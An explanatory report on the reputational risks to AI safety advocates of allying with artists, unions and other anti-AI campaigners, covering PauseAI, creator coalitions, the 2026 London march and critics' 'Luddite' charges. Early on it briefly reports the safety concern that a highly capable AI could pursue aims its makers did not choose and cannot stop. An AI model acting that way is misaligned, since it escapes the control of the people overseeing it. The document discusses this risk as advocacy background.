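# Reputational Risks of Tying AI Safety to the Anti-AI Backlash of Artists and Workers

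## What is the anti-AI backlash, and how can AI safety be tied to it?

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The gravest such harm is existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The anti-AI backlash is broader. It includes organised and informal opposition to AI over creative work, jobs, data centres and everyday life, from lawsuits and union contracts to boycotts and calls for bans. The two groups began with different complaints, and many of their members still disagree about which matters more. Since 2025, though, some safety advocates have signed statements with actors and musicians and marched in London beside other opponents of AI. Some of their colleagues welcome these alliances, while others fear that they let critics portray the whole field as anti-technology.

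### What AI safety advocates want

Their demands come from a worry about losing control of AI. Companies train AI models by running enormous computations over data. Safety advocates think that a system much more capable than people might pursue aims its makers did not choose and cannot stop it from pursuing. *Anti-AI Explained* (Rumage, 2025) recounts how Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in 2023 to warn the public about this.

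As one remedy, PauseAI (2024), a campaign group founded by Joep Meindertsma, asks governments to halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. It counts a system as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The group wants every UN member state to sign a treaty, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs and new deployments. The rules would exempt narrow systems, such as software that helps diagnose cancer from images. Stop AI, a smaller protest group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can.

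The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has drawn more signatures with a shorter text, its Statement on Superintelligence, which appeared on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute's list of open letters appears to show 134,015 signatures.

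Others in the field want governments to license or audit frontier models (the most capable at any given time) rather than impose a halt. They often propose a threshold of computing power above which a developer must accept outside oversight.

None of this would by itself pay an illustrator or protect an actor's voice. The core of PauseAI's plan would stop the training of stronger general systems but leave most existing ones alone, so picture and music generators already on the market could stay there.

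### What artists and unions want

Creators' grievances start with the data used to train generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. Developers gathered very large collections of human work, much of it without asking. In December 2022, after ArtStation, a website where artists show their portfolios, began to host AI-generated pictures, its users flooded the site with an anti-AI emblem. ArtStation removed the protest images, saying they broke its terms of service. A year later, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that creators had asked for consent, credit and compensation, and for a system that is, in the words of one heading, "opt-in. Not opt-out" (FTC, 2023).

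Coalitions then took up these demands. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, whose members include publishers, authors, music businesses, photographers and unions, started in Britain on 16 December 2024 (Association of Online Publishers, *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Calls On Government To Protect Copyright*, 2024). Its members want copyright law to stay strong enough that AI developers must buy licences, and want developers to disclose which works they collect and how they use them. The coalition's *Principles and Statement* compares creative work to electricity, which technology firms pay for without complaint.

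The American counterpart, the Creators Coalition on AI, launched a year later, in December 2025, with more than 500 signatories. Its 18 founders included the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists its four priorities: transparency, consent and compensation for data; protection of jobs; safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse; and human authorship. On 22 January 2026 another group, the Human Artistry Campaign, began a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation" with the support of nearly 800 creators. It demanded licensing, enforcement and a right to opt out of training, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). One signatory was Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff in a class action by book authors that the AI developer Anthropic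 agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in September 2025.

Unions have used contracts to limit how studios use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that bars studios from using it to replace them or forcing them to use it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified new terms in June 2026, with 91% in favour on a turnout of about 19%. Producers now have to show that a "synthetic performer", a character that AI generates without copying a particular actor, brings "significant additional value" before they use one. The contract doesn't define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so its force will depend on later disputes. The contract also covers digital replicas, computer-made copies of real performers. Studios may not use replicas to replace strikers and must have an "articulable business reason" to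 scan an actor, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. SAG-AFTRA also supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give individuals a property right in their own voice and likeness.

Most of these organisations say they do not oppose AI as such. Movieguide's *Who's Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?* quotes the Creators Coalition as saying, "This is not a full rejection of AI." The British coalition speaks of collaboration with developers. The Human Artistry Campaign goes further, declaring that with licensing "it is possible to have it all", meaning both advanced, rapidly developing AI and respect for creators' rights (Complete Music Update, 2026). PauseAI wants nearly the opposite. A songwriter who would accept fast progress in return for royalties can share an opponent with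 someone who wants progress to stop, but that may change once AI companies offer to pay.

The backlash is harsher among independent artists and at the fairs where they sell their work. UK Games Expo, Britain's largest tabletop gaming convention, had no rule on AI at its 2026 show, and Wargamer's *Tabletop creators push back against AI at UK Games Expo 2026* found vendors there openly selling AI-made art. The organisers had also promoted a game made mostly with AI, and anger online grew when people found that negative comments were disappearing. For the next show, in June 2027, the organisers now require exhibitors' products to be "created by humans using their own skills", with exceptions for spell-checking and minor editing. Exhibitors who refuse to remove offending goods risk having their booth closed and being banned from later shows, as Tom's Hardware reported in *UK Games Expo bans games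 and art made mostly using AI*.

Even a ban of this kind need not come from hostility to the technology. MCM Comic Con's *AI Policy* excludes AI-made products from its stalls, but the organisers say they "fully embrace" the value of AI in many settings, including their own business. The comics press can be less conciliatory. In November 2026, Oliver's *Broken Frontier 'Six to Watch' Artists Make a Stand Against AI Slop* announced an anti-AI sticker rally at the Thought Bubble festival and described British independent comics as united against "the existential threat of generative AI 'art'". Oliver uses "existential" to mean the end of a craft and a living, whereas a safety advocate uses it to mean the death of everyone.

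Artists are less united than he suggests. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, reanalysed survey answers from 252 working artists in the United States. Sixty saw AI art models purely as a threat, 44 purely as a good thing, and 55 (21.8%) as both. The rest were neutral on at least one of the two questions or agreed with neither. Among artists who had used the models, 29.7% held both views, compared with 10.9% of those who had not. The sample is small and leans towards painters and photographers, so the percentages may not carry over to musicians or actors, but they suggest that the loudest campaigns speak for only part of the profession. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free copyright licences, published an open letter from more than 70 artists who use generative AI, and it noted that such artists had faced harassment and even death threats.

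### Who the Luddites were

Critics call people who resist new machines Luddites. The name goes back to December 1811, when employers around Nottingham began to receive letters signed "General Ludd", who was probably fictional. The senders were skilled textile workers. Factory owners had brought in machines and hired cheap, untrained labour, including children, to run them. The workers wanted decent wages, regulation, qualified machine operators and quality standards for cloth. When nobody met these demands, they broke into factories at night and smashed thousands of machines between 1811 and 1813, but spared employers who paid properly. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged dozens of rebels and imprisoned or transported dozens more. This account follows the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset.

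"Luddite" came to mean someone who hates technology or fails to understand it. In the 1960s, the historian E. P. Thompson began to rehabilitate the original Luddites as people who defended their livelihoods when strikes were illegal. The journalist Brian Merchant went further in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He argues that the Luddites understood the machines well and objected to how owners used them, and that those in power later deliberately portrayed them as dangerous fools so that people would ignore them. Merchant smashed a printer at his book launch in their honour. Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer who wanted a return to pre-industrial life, had done the same to a computer nearly thirty years earlier.

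Some people use "neo-Luddite" as an insult, while others embrace it. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning wrote notes towards a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and in 2024 a group of human-rights advocates used the term approvingly in Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*. They did not want to join the safety field. They complained that talk of existential risk had drawn attention away from the harm AI already does to marginalised people, and they called "AI safety", as people then used the phrase, a distraction. Some of those who most readily accept the label are therefore critics of AI safety advocates, which makes it harder to treat neo-Luddites and safety advocates as a single camp.

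### Five degrees of tie

Reporters often treat AI safety and the anti-AI backlash as one movement. Rumage describes a single "anti-AI movement" that includes PauseAI, visual artists, record labels and people who set traps for web crawlers. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* groups "Stealing Isn't Innovation" with ControlAI, which lobbies British parliamentarians for safeguards on advanced AI. Safety advocates have little control over this coverage, but they can decide how closely to tie themselves to the backlash. There are roughly five degrees, from weak to strong: signing the same statement, sharing a platform, backing an ally's demand, funding the ally, and merging into one movement.

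Signing a joint statement commits a person to its text and little else. Gordon-Levitt, who helped found the Creators Coalition, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and nobody takes Rice's signature as an endorsement of Bannon. Signatories need not even like the wording. The blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, a researcher who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, signed the statement although he would have written a different one.

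Sharing a platform means speaking at the same rally or marching behind the same banner. Advocates are still responsible only for what they say, but audiences see them next to other people's signs, both in person and later in photographs.

The third degree is a change in what an organisation asks for. In 2024, PauseAI's list of proposed measures included a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, on the grounds that it would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. The last of these is a safety reason for supporting an artists' cause. The ban is also blunter than what most creators' groups request, since they would allow the training if developers paid for it. A critic can fairly ask whether PauseAI cares about copyright or is only using it to slow AI development.

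A safety donor might go further by paying for an artists' lawsuit or a union's advertising. The donor and the recipient would then both face accusations of astroturfing, which means presenting a funded and organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. A safety group's spending on its own campaign raises a different and smaller problem, because the public can see whose campaign it is.

In the closest form of alliance, the groups share a name and a programme, and each is held responsible for the whole programme. The Future of Life Institute has moved in this direction with the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which it presented as the goals of an "emerging pro-human movement".

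The order is approximate, because a line in a policy document binds an organisation more than a speech does, but far fewer people will notice it.

### Why reputation matters to a small field

SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members and can stop film production. The Future of Life Institute, which calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, has a little over 35 full-time staff. Safety advocates cannot strike, and the event they warn about has not happened, so most people can judge the warning only by judging who gives it. The field has therefore relied on scientific standing. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, notes that the signatories of the superintelligence statement include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, and groups the statement with the Center's own 2023 letter on extinction risk. The statement also makes scientific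 consensus the first condition for lifting the prohibition it calls for.

This makes the field vulnerable to stigma by association, the habit of judging people by the reputation of those they are linked with. A legislator who dismisses a warning from Hinton as general dislike of new technology no longer has to weigh what Hinton knows. The suspicion is common enough that sympathetic reporters answer it in advance. Ginnia Cheng's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published in Huck, covers artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, and also profiles a PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. Cheng assures readers that the volunteer "is no technophobe".

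## Why do some AI safety advocates fear the association?

Safety advocates were arguing about whether to support artists before any formal alliance existed. In December 2022, the month of the ArtStation protest, AI researcher Matthew Barnett heard friends say it was worth siding with opponents of AI art to slow AI down. He replied on 26 December with *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers debate. Barnett (2022) objected to helping artists pass their particular policies on the theory that any delay was "better than nothing", but not to people who said they wanted delay for their own reasons.

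Barnett worried about bad laws and hardly mentioned reputation. Opponents of the association often confuse three separate risks. A safety group can look bad because of what an ally says or does. It can back a bad policy, which would do damage even if nobody knew who had supported it. It can also lose control of its agenda to its allies. Each of these can happen without the others. PauseAI's proposed copyright ban may have been bad policy, but it probably did little to the group's image. A scientist who signs a short statement beside Steve Bannon may harm their reputation without backing a bad policy. The risks also need different remedies, since a public disclaimer may protect a group's image but cannot repair a law.

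### Backing bad policy

Barnett argued that opponents of AI art do not fear extinction, so their rules would reduce that danger only by coincidence. Developers need computing power, data and better algorithms, and a limit on one does not stop progress on the other two. If a government later lifts the limit, AI may improve suddenly, because developers can combine the resource they lacked with the advances made in the meantime. Safety researchers call this an overhang. Barnett put more weight on how limits affect the kind of AI that developers build, because some kinds are easier to align, or get to pursue the intended aims. He wanted rules that slow only the dangerous parts of the field.

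Several commenters on Barnett's post saw more overlap than he did. One, scasper, argued that almost any rule that makes AI harder to develop or less profitable also slows risky work, partly by cutting the income of the companies doing it. Lauro Langosco thought this effect was clear and the harm to alignment speculative. Jsevillamol went through the rules that artists seemed likely to demand and thought compulsory labels on AI-made content looked slightly good for safety, but was undecided about opt-in training data, removing copyright protection from AI images, and pressing social media sites to show such images less.

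Checking each rule this way makes more sense than accepting or rejecting the artists' whole programme, and Barnett moved towards this approach. When the commenter Davidmanheim complained that the post encouraged people to condemn collaboration without saying which kinds were bad, Barnett said, as an example, that he would not fund the artists' lobbying effort. He added that he was not asking anyone to refuse to work with neo-Luddites, and he put the word "slightly" back into his title.

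Barnett also feared that a poor rule would be hard to replace with a better one. The commenter Dzoldzaya replied that nobody gets the best rules at the first attempt, and that safety advocates are too few to choose the rules anyway. They can hope only to negotiate with groups that want other things. Barnett gave no example of a law that had blocked a better one, and his premise seems especially weak for copyright. A legislature that makes developers pay to use novels can still require licenses for frontier models a year later. The risk grows if legislators feel they have "dealt with AI" and move on. But artists will press for their rules whether or not safety advocates help, so staying away would not remove that risk.

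Barnett's most specific fear was that if artists won a complete overhaul of copyright law, companies might have to train commercial models on works in the public domain. He wrote that talking to the result might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago, and that researchers might also lose data they need for alignment. Quintin Pope agreed, arguing that today's language models take on human values mainly by imitating what people write, so a narrower pool of writers would be risky, and unfair to everyone it left out.

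The commenter c.trout pointed out that most artists had not asked for this. They wanted developers to seek permission or pay, as music companies already expected. The creators' coalitions that formed later demanded much the same. Jsevillamol added that the data most useful for alignment, such as scores and direct feedback, was unlikely to be public.

Scasper asked for a believable story in which a data limit hurts alignment research more than it hurts dangerous research. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, came closest to giving one. She imagined three levels of computing power and data. At the lowest, developers with good theory could build a transformative AI if they did no safety work. A safe version would need somewhat more, because safeguards use resources. At the highest level, developers could accidentally build a dangerous system with today's cruder methods, even without good theory.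 The best limit would therefore sit between the middle and top levels. A limit below all three would give researchers more time, but if governments relaxed it gradually, there would be a period when developers could build a dangerous system but not yet a safe one. Kosoy only guessed at the order of the levels and called her conclusion uncertain. She also thought most limits on data and computing power might well do more good than harm.

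Barnett made an exception for people who expect very powerful AI within five years. For them, he wrote, helping vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". People who expect it later, he argued, would have other chances to call openly for regulation on the grounds of extinction risk. The exception covers many of the people most eager for allies, including the PauseAI volunteer who expects extinction within two years. But a copyright overhaul that takes Congress several years would come too late to slow a system that arrives in three.

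In April 2025 Barnett joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to "enable the full automation of the economy", as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, called one of his co-founders, Tamay Besiroglu, a traitor. By August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for some of the company's staff and a licence to its technology, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). It completed the hiring deal the next month, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Barnett had been open about his sympathies in 2022, when he said that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be of enormous value and that protecting incomes was not worth a technologically poorer world. None of this refutes what he wrote about data, and someone who rejects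 his 2022 judgement can still accept his point about badly aimed rules.

### Looking bad

In September 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht discussed AI safety's image in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He was responding to plans for a popular movement, not to artists as such, and he would welcome separate, narrow groups, including artists who campaign on copyright. He feared a broad movement started and funded by safety organisations, because it would have to recruit people through their worries about jobs, the environment and technology companies.

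A movement like that will sometimes embarrass itself, and Leicht gave two reasons why expert groups would take the blame. Few people outside the field know its arguments, so a rowdy protest may form their whole idea of it. The field also has opponents looking for ways to discredit it. Leicht recalled how badly the field had suffered from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency magnate who had given money to safety causes. Visible protests tend to attract more coverage than that connection did.

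Part of this soon looked prescient. Later in 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. But this activist and the donor in Leicht's example both came from the safety side, so a group that refused to share a platform with illustrators would have been just as exposed to both.

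Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* uses the same concern to argue for more allies. After a violent attack that safety insiders condemned and some general opponents of AI celebrated, it suggested that technical experts had sounded the alarm too early, before anyone had built a broad coalition that could turn frightened people's anger into political action. This is a guess about the causes of one attack. The celebrations also weaken the argument, since a safety group with more allies like those who celebrated would have had more to explain.

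Leicht also objected that shared funding would tie safety organisations to radical protesters. He accepted that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart. But he thought the public could not do so in this case, because the same donors would probably fund both the protesters and the policy experts, and senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking the field's funding. This is a strong objection to a movement that safety donors create. It is much weaker against an alliance with an actors' union, which has its own members and would exist without them.

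Leicht also expected organised support to make spontaneous support count for less. To a politician, 5,000 campaigners matter mainly as a sign that many more people feel the same, and they stop being one when the politician learns that someone recruited them. His example was the vote by 99 senators to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced the public's opposition, and supporters of the moratorium could not dismiss it as manufactured. He suspected they could have if a funded movement had been behind it. PauseAI did take part, but he thought its contribution was too small beside Bannon's to matter.

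This is a prediction, and the episode fits poorly with the case for keeping away from allies, since people with very different politics won it together. Legislators also hear from funded campaigns on the other side. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates with a pro-AI agenda, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Politicians who know this may trust everyone a little less, though a small field that relies on its reputation for honesty probably has more to lose from being accused of astroturfing than an industry does.

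Some advocates think their colleagues worry too much about the association. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for lobbying politicians directly, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from superintelligence. He thinks policy groups guard their respectability as though they had already explained the risk and only had to persuade people of it. If he is right, many legislators have no existing opinion of the field for an ally to change for the worse. An association with artists might then be harmless, or it might be the first thing those legislators learn about the field.

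### Losing control of the agenda

Leicht observed that members commit to a movement because of a broad idea and a specific demand, and tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. But safety policy has to change often because the technology does. In 2024, PauseAI asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training runs. Leicht judged that a movement built around either demand would already be unworkable. Leaders also can't show members that their work is reducing the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Without visible results, Leicht expected members to turn to causes that are easier to pursue, such as corporate power, discrimination or the environment.

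A march in London on 28 February 2026 was a small test of this. PauseAI UK organised it with several other groups, chiefly Pull the Plug, which concentrates on the harms AI already causes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, wrote in *Quick takes* (2026) shortly before the march that most people in AI safety like such coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet the actual partners. He had kept PauseAI UK's demands and sign-up page separate from Pull the Plug's.

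*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The marcher estimated the crowd at about 300. The protest's stated aim was to get the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle, but speakers also attacked monopolies and nuclear power, and the mood struck the marcher as "generic lefty anti-big-tech". At a public assembly afterwards, three of the six people at the marcher's table worried mostly about extinction. The final summary put extinction first, but as one item in a long list. Another table reported that everyone there could agree on a right to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

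The marcher might join another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that attendance had gone up and that dilution had done little harm. Someone else estimated from sign-ups that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI supporters by three to one, which would help to explain the mood. These impressions from a handful of participants suggest that PauseAI UK lost control of the march's tone, though its own demands did not change.

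Miller doubts that the demands will drift, because PauseAI's policy is in its name, which makes it harder to distort than a goal like "environmental justice". He also thinks that leaders can be honest about their motives by saying that they care mostly about extinction and would like a coalition with artists who have lost work. The name does make it hard to swap the demand for another, but it leaves open what should pause, for how long, and what would end the pause.

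Safety researchers use the term "conflationary alliance" for a group whose members share a word but understand it differently, and who stay together because nobody settles the difference. According to *Conflationary Alliances*, big-tent politics, which admits people with many different reasons, tends to produce such alliances but doesn't have to. The ambiguity causes trouble when someone offers the coalition part of what it wants. "Safe AI" might satisfy an actor once a studio needs her consent to copy her voice, while a researcher who fears superintelligence would have gained nothing. PauseAI US tries to avoid this problem by welcoming people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer.

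Allies may also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told the same publication that passionate people with a "really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation" would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave the water use of data centres as an example. Campaigners against data centres often point out that many of them cool their computers by evaporating water. The London marcher listed water use among the "dumb" concerns about AI.

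The dispute over AI's water use mixes local and national questions. A large data centre can strain a town that draws on the same scarce supply, but the claim that AI is draining a whole country is harder to defend, because farming uses far more water. Safety groups that share a platform with people making such claims put their own credibility at risk. A legislator can check a figure for water use but not a forecast of extinction, and if the figure proves wrong, the legislator has a reason to doubt the forecast too. Policies aimed at water use may also fail to address safety concerns, since a developer can switch to another cooling method and train the same model.

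Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks that technical people underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects, and that some are "very rude and dismissive". She doesn't consider public misunderstanding a reason to leave the public out.

One reply to Miller's announcement questioned whether a larger coalition would help. The commenter thought the measures that would help substantially are radical, such as a cap of eight GPUs (the chips that run AI) for any private owner or an agreement with China to pause frontier development. In the commenter's view, politicians would accept these only if they had a nearly accurate picture of superintelligence, and speeches about present-day harms distract from it. If that is right, even a coalition of millions formed around deepfakes and royalties would fail to win those measures.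 The argument is much weaker for advocates who would settle for licences or audits, which are easier for politicians to accept. It also depends on allies never changing their minds, whereas the PauseAI volunteer who defended the London march described the fear of losing control over one's life and work as a natural way into the fear of extinction.

### The climate comparison

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that prominent safety advocates who comment on housing or foreign wars use up credibility that the whole movement shares. It compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, so people start to doubt the threat and see it as one more political cause. The essay accepts that the movement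 cannot avoid politics over computing power, licences and treaties. It calls these issues "load-bearing" and everything else "hobby politics".

The writer points to climate change as a warning, because it became partisan despite its universal message. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades and billions making it look left-wing. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already resembled what the left wanted. Climate activists then took up many other causes, and Republicans who might have been persuaded concluded that supporting climate action meant supporting causes they disliked.

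The essay ends with three rules:

- Safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan. They should endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI safety, and hold no institutional opinion on anything else.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more that person should keep other causes private.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

By the writer's own account, though, the industry campaign and the resemblance to left-wing policy would have worked against even the most disciplined activists, and the essay gives no evidence of how much the undisciplined ones added to the problem. A commenter also found the history too simple, since about half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action. The commenter thought AI safety was more likely to divide nationalists from internationalists.

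Rogers credits the climate movement with uniting very different groups behind the aim of slowing and reversing global heating, and wonders whether people worried about AI could also agree on one aim. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* thinks it is too early to copy that approach, because scientists agree about climate change but do not yet agree about extinction from AI. The critic thinks this lack of consensus drives many in PauseAI to bring together every opponent of AI, including neo-Luddites.

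Other readers of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* wanted closer ties with the left. One blamed the movement's aversion to left-wing politics for sending safety-minded people into AI companies, where they helped speed up the AI race. Another commenter expected AI to kill everyone through a dictatorship, and so wanted the movement to worry more about concentrated power. That reader might see a union's fight with a studio as close to the main cause. The essayist replied that much of the left considers AI a scam and so doesn't believe it will transform the world. Republicans also hold power, and several, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have shown serious concern about AI. A Transformer reader warned that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration.

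The essay's examples of hobby politics don't involve AI, so it is unclear how its rules apply to artists. A campaign for royalties would seem not to be load-bearing, since paying illustrators prevents no catastrophe. But if slowing AI is enough to make a policy load-bearing, almost any restriction could qualify. Slowing AI was part of the reason for PauseAI's copyright ban.

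## Do critics call safety advocates anti-technology because of their allies?

Opponents of AI safety were already calling people who warned about AI "Luddites" almost ten years before safety advocates signed statements with actors and musicians, so those alliances cannot be the source of the charge. This counts against Leicht's worry about image, which assumes that allies would give the field's opponents something new to use against it.

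### What critics said before the alliances

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-innovation think tank in Washington, named ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) accused "neo-Luddites" of wanting a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". One nomination went to "alarmists" who spoke of an AI apocalypse. Others went to advocates of a ban on killer robots, to governments that had sided with taxi drivers against car-sharing services, and to the Center for Food Safety for fighting genetically modified food. AI researchers had no alliance with taxi drivers or food campaigners. ITIF grouped the nominees together because it thought they all stood in the way of progress.

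After a month of public voting, ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January 2016 that the AI alarmists had won with 27%. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Elon Musk nor Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers who had nevertheless given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse, and he feared that doomsday talk would erode support for AI research. Atkinson thought respected scientists were lending their good name to Luddites, whereas safety advocates today worry that their allies will damage their own reputation.

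Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went much further in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the firm's site, a16z, on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). He called the fear of AI a moral panic of the kind that every important technology provokes. He then questioned the motives of the people who spread it, using the economists' terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned sincerely against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. In his account, the bootleggers of AI are those who would gain from rules that shut out competitors. He expected them to win, as he thought the big banks had won when Congress reformed banking in 2010.

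Andreessen counted paid safety researchers among the bootleggers. He called people who fear extinction an apocalyptic cult and said their position was "already calling for physical violence". He was referring to government measures, from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres.

He also used the word "doomers" for people who think automation destroys jobs. He argued that they commit what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. In his view, machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and new firms hire people to supply them. He thought this would hold even if AI could do every existing job. A safety advocate who allies with a union would have to answer this argument as well as the ones about extinction, and the answer depends on whether any work would remain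 that people could do better or more cheaply than machines.

In October 2023 Andreessen published a second text on a16z, his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it he wrote that society had endured a six-decade campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". He thought the campaign operated under several names, and listed "existential risk" first, ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He added that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. He said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

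Together, these two texts already accused safety advocates of fearing technology, seeking control over others, serving companies and inviting violence. Andreessen had also put extinction researchers and anxious workers under one label, although no alliance had prompted him to.

### The charges since the alliances began

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known attack of 2025 on safety advocates less than three weeks after the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included actors. He wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. She calculated that a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried,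 had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. Most of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has paid for much of the field.

Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap can't show that donations made Americans more pessimistic, because the two countries also have very different economies and news media. What Americans fear is also evidence against his claim. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the risks the billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its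 concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A billion dollars spent spreading fear of extinction should have put it higher in that ranking.

Some of the money does go to persuasion. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make media about AI safety, and ControlAI paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views. Sacks was criticizing something real, but he had no evidence that it caused the distrust he complained about. Roytburg's account of Sacks's post includes nothing about artists or unions. Their anger would have been awkward for Sacks, because they had been protesting about AI for years on their own.

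By April 2026 super PACs, which can spend without limit on American elections, had also taken up the word "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that those backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump accused the safety community of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The complaint about Anthropic has some factual basis, because Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both invested early in the company and fund safety work. Anthropic has said that every AI company, itself included, needs more scrutiny. The accusers have interests too, since OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Andreessen was one of the three founders of the super PAC network Leading the Future. He had written some of the harshest attacks of 2023, and the network he helped create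 is the best-funded opposition of 2026.

The attacks multiplied in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. An essayist in the online publication Dossier saw this as an attempt to build an "AI cartel", arguing that small competitors could not afford to comply with the new rules, while the leading companies would keep their lead. The essayist also relayed an attack by Vice President JD Vance, who asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested their campaign might be a "Trojan horse".

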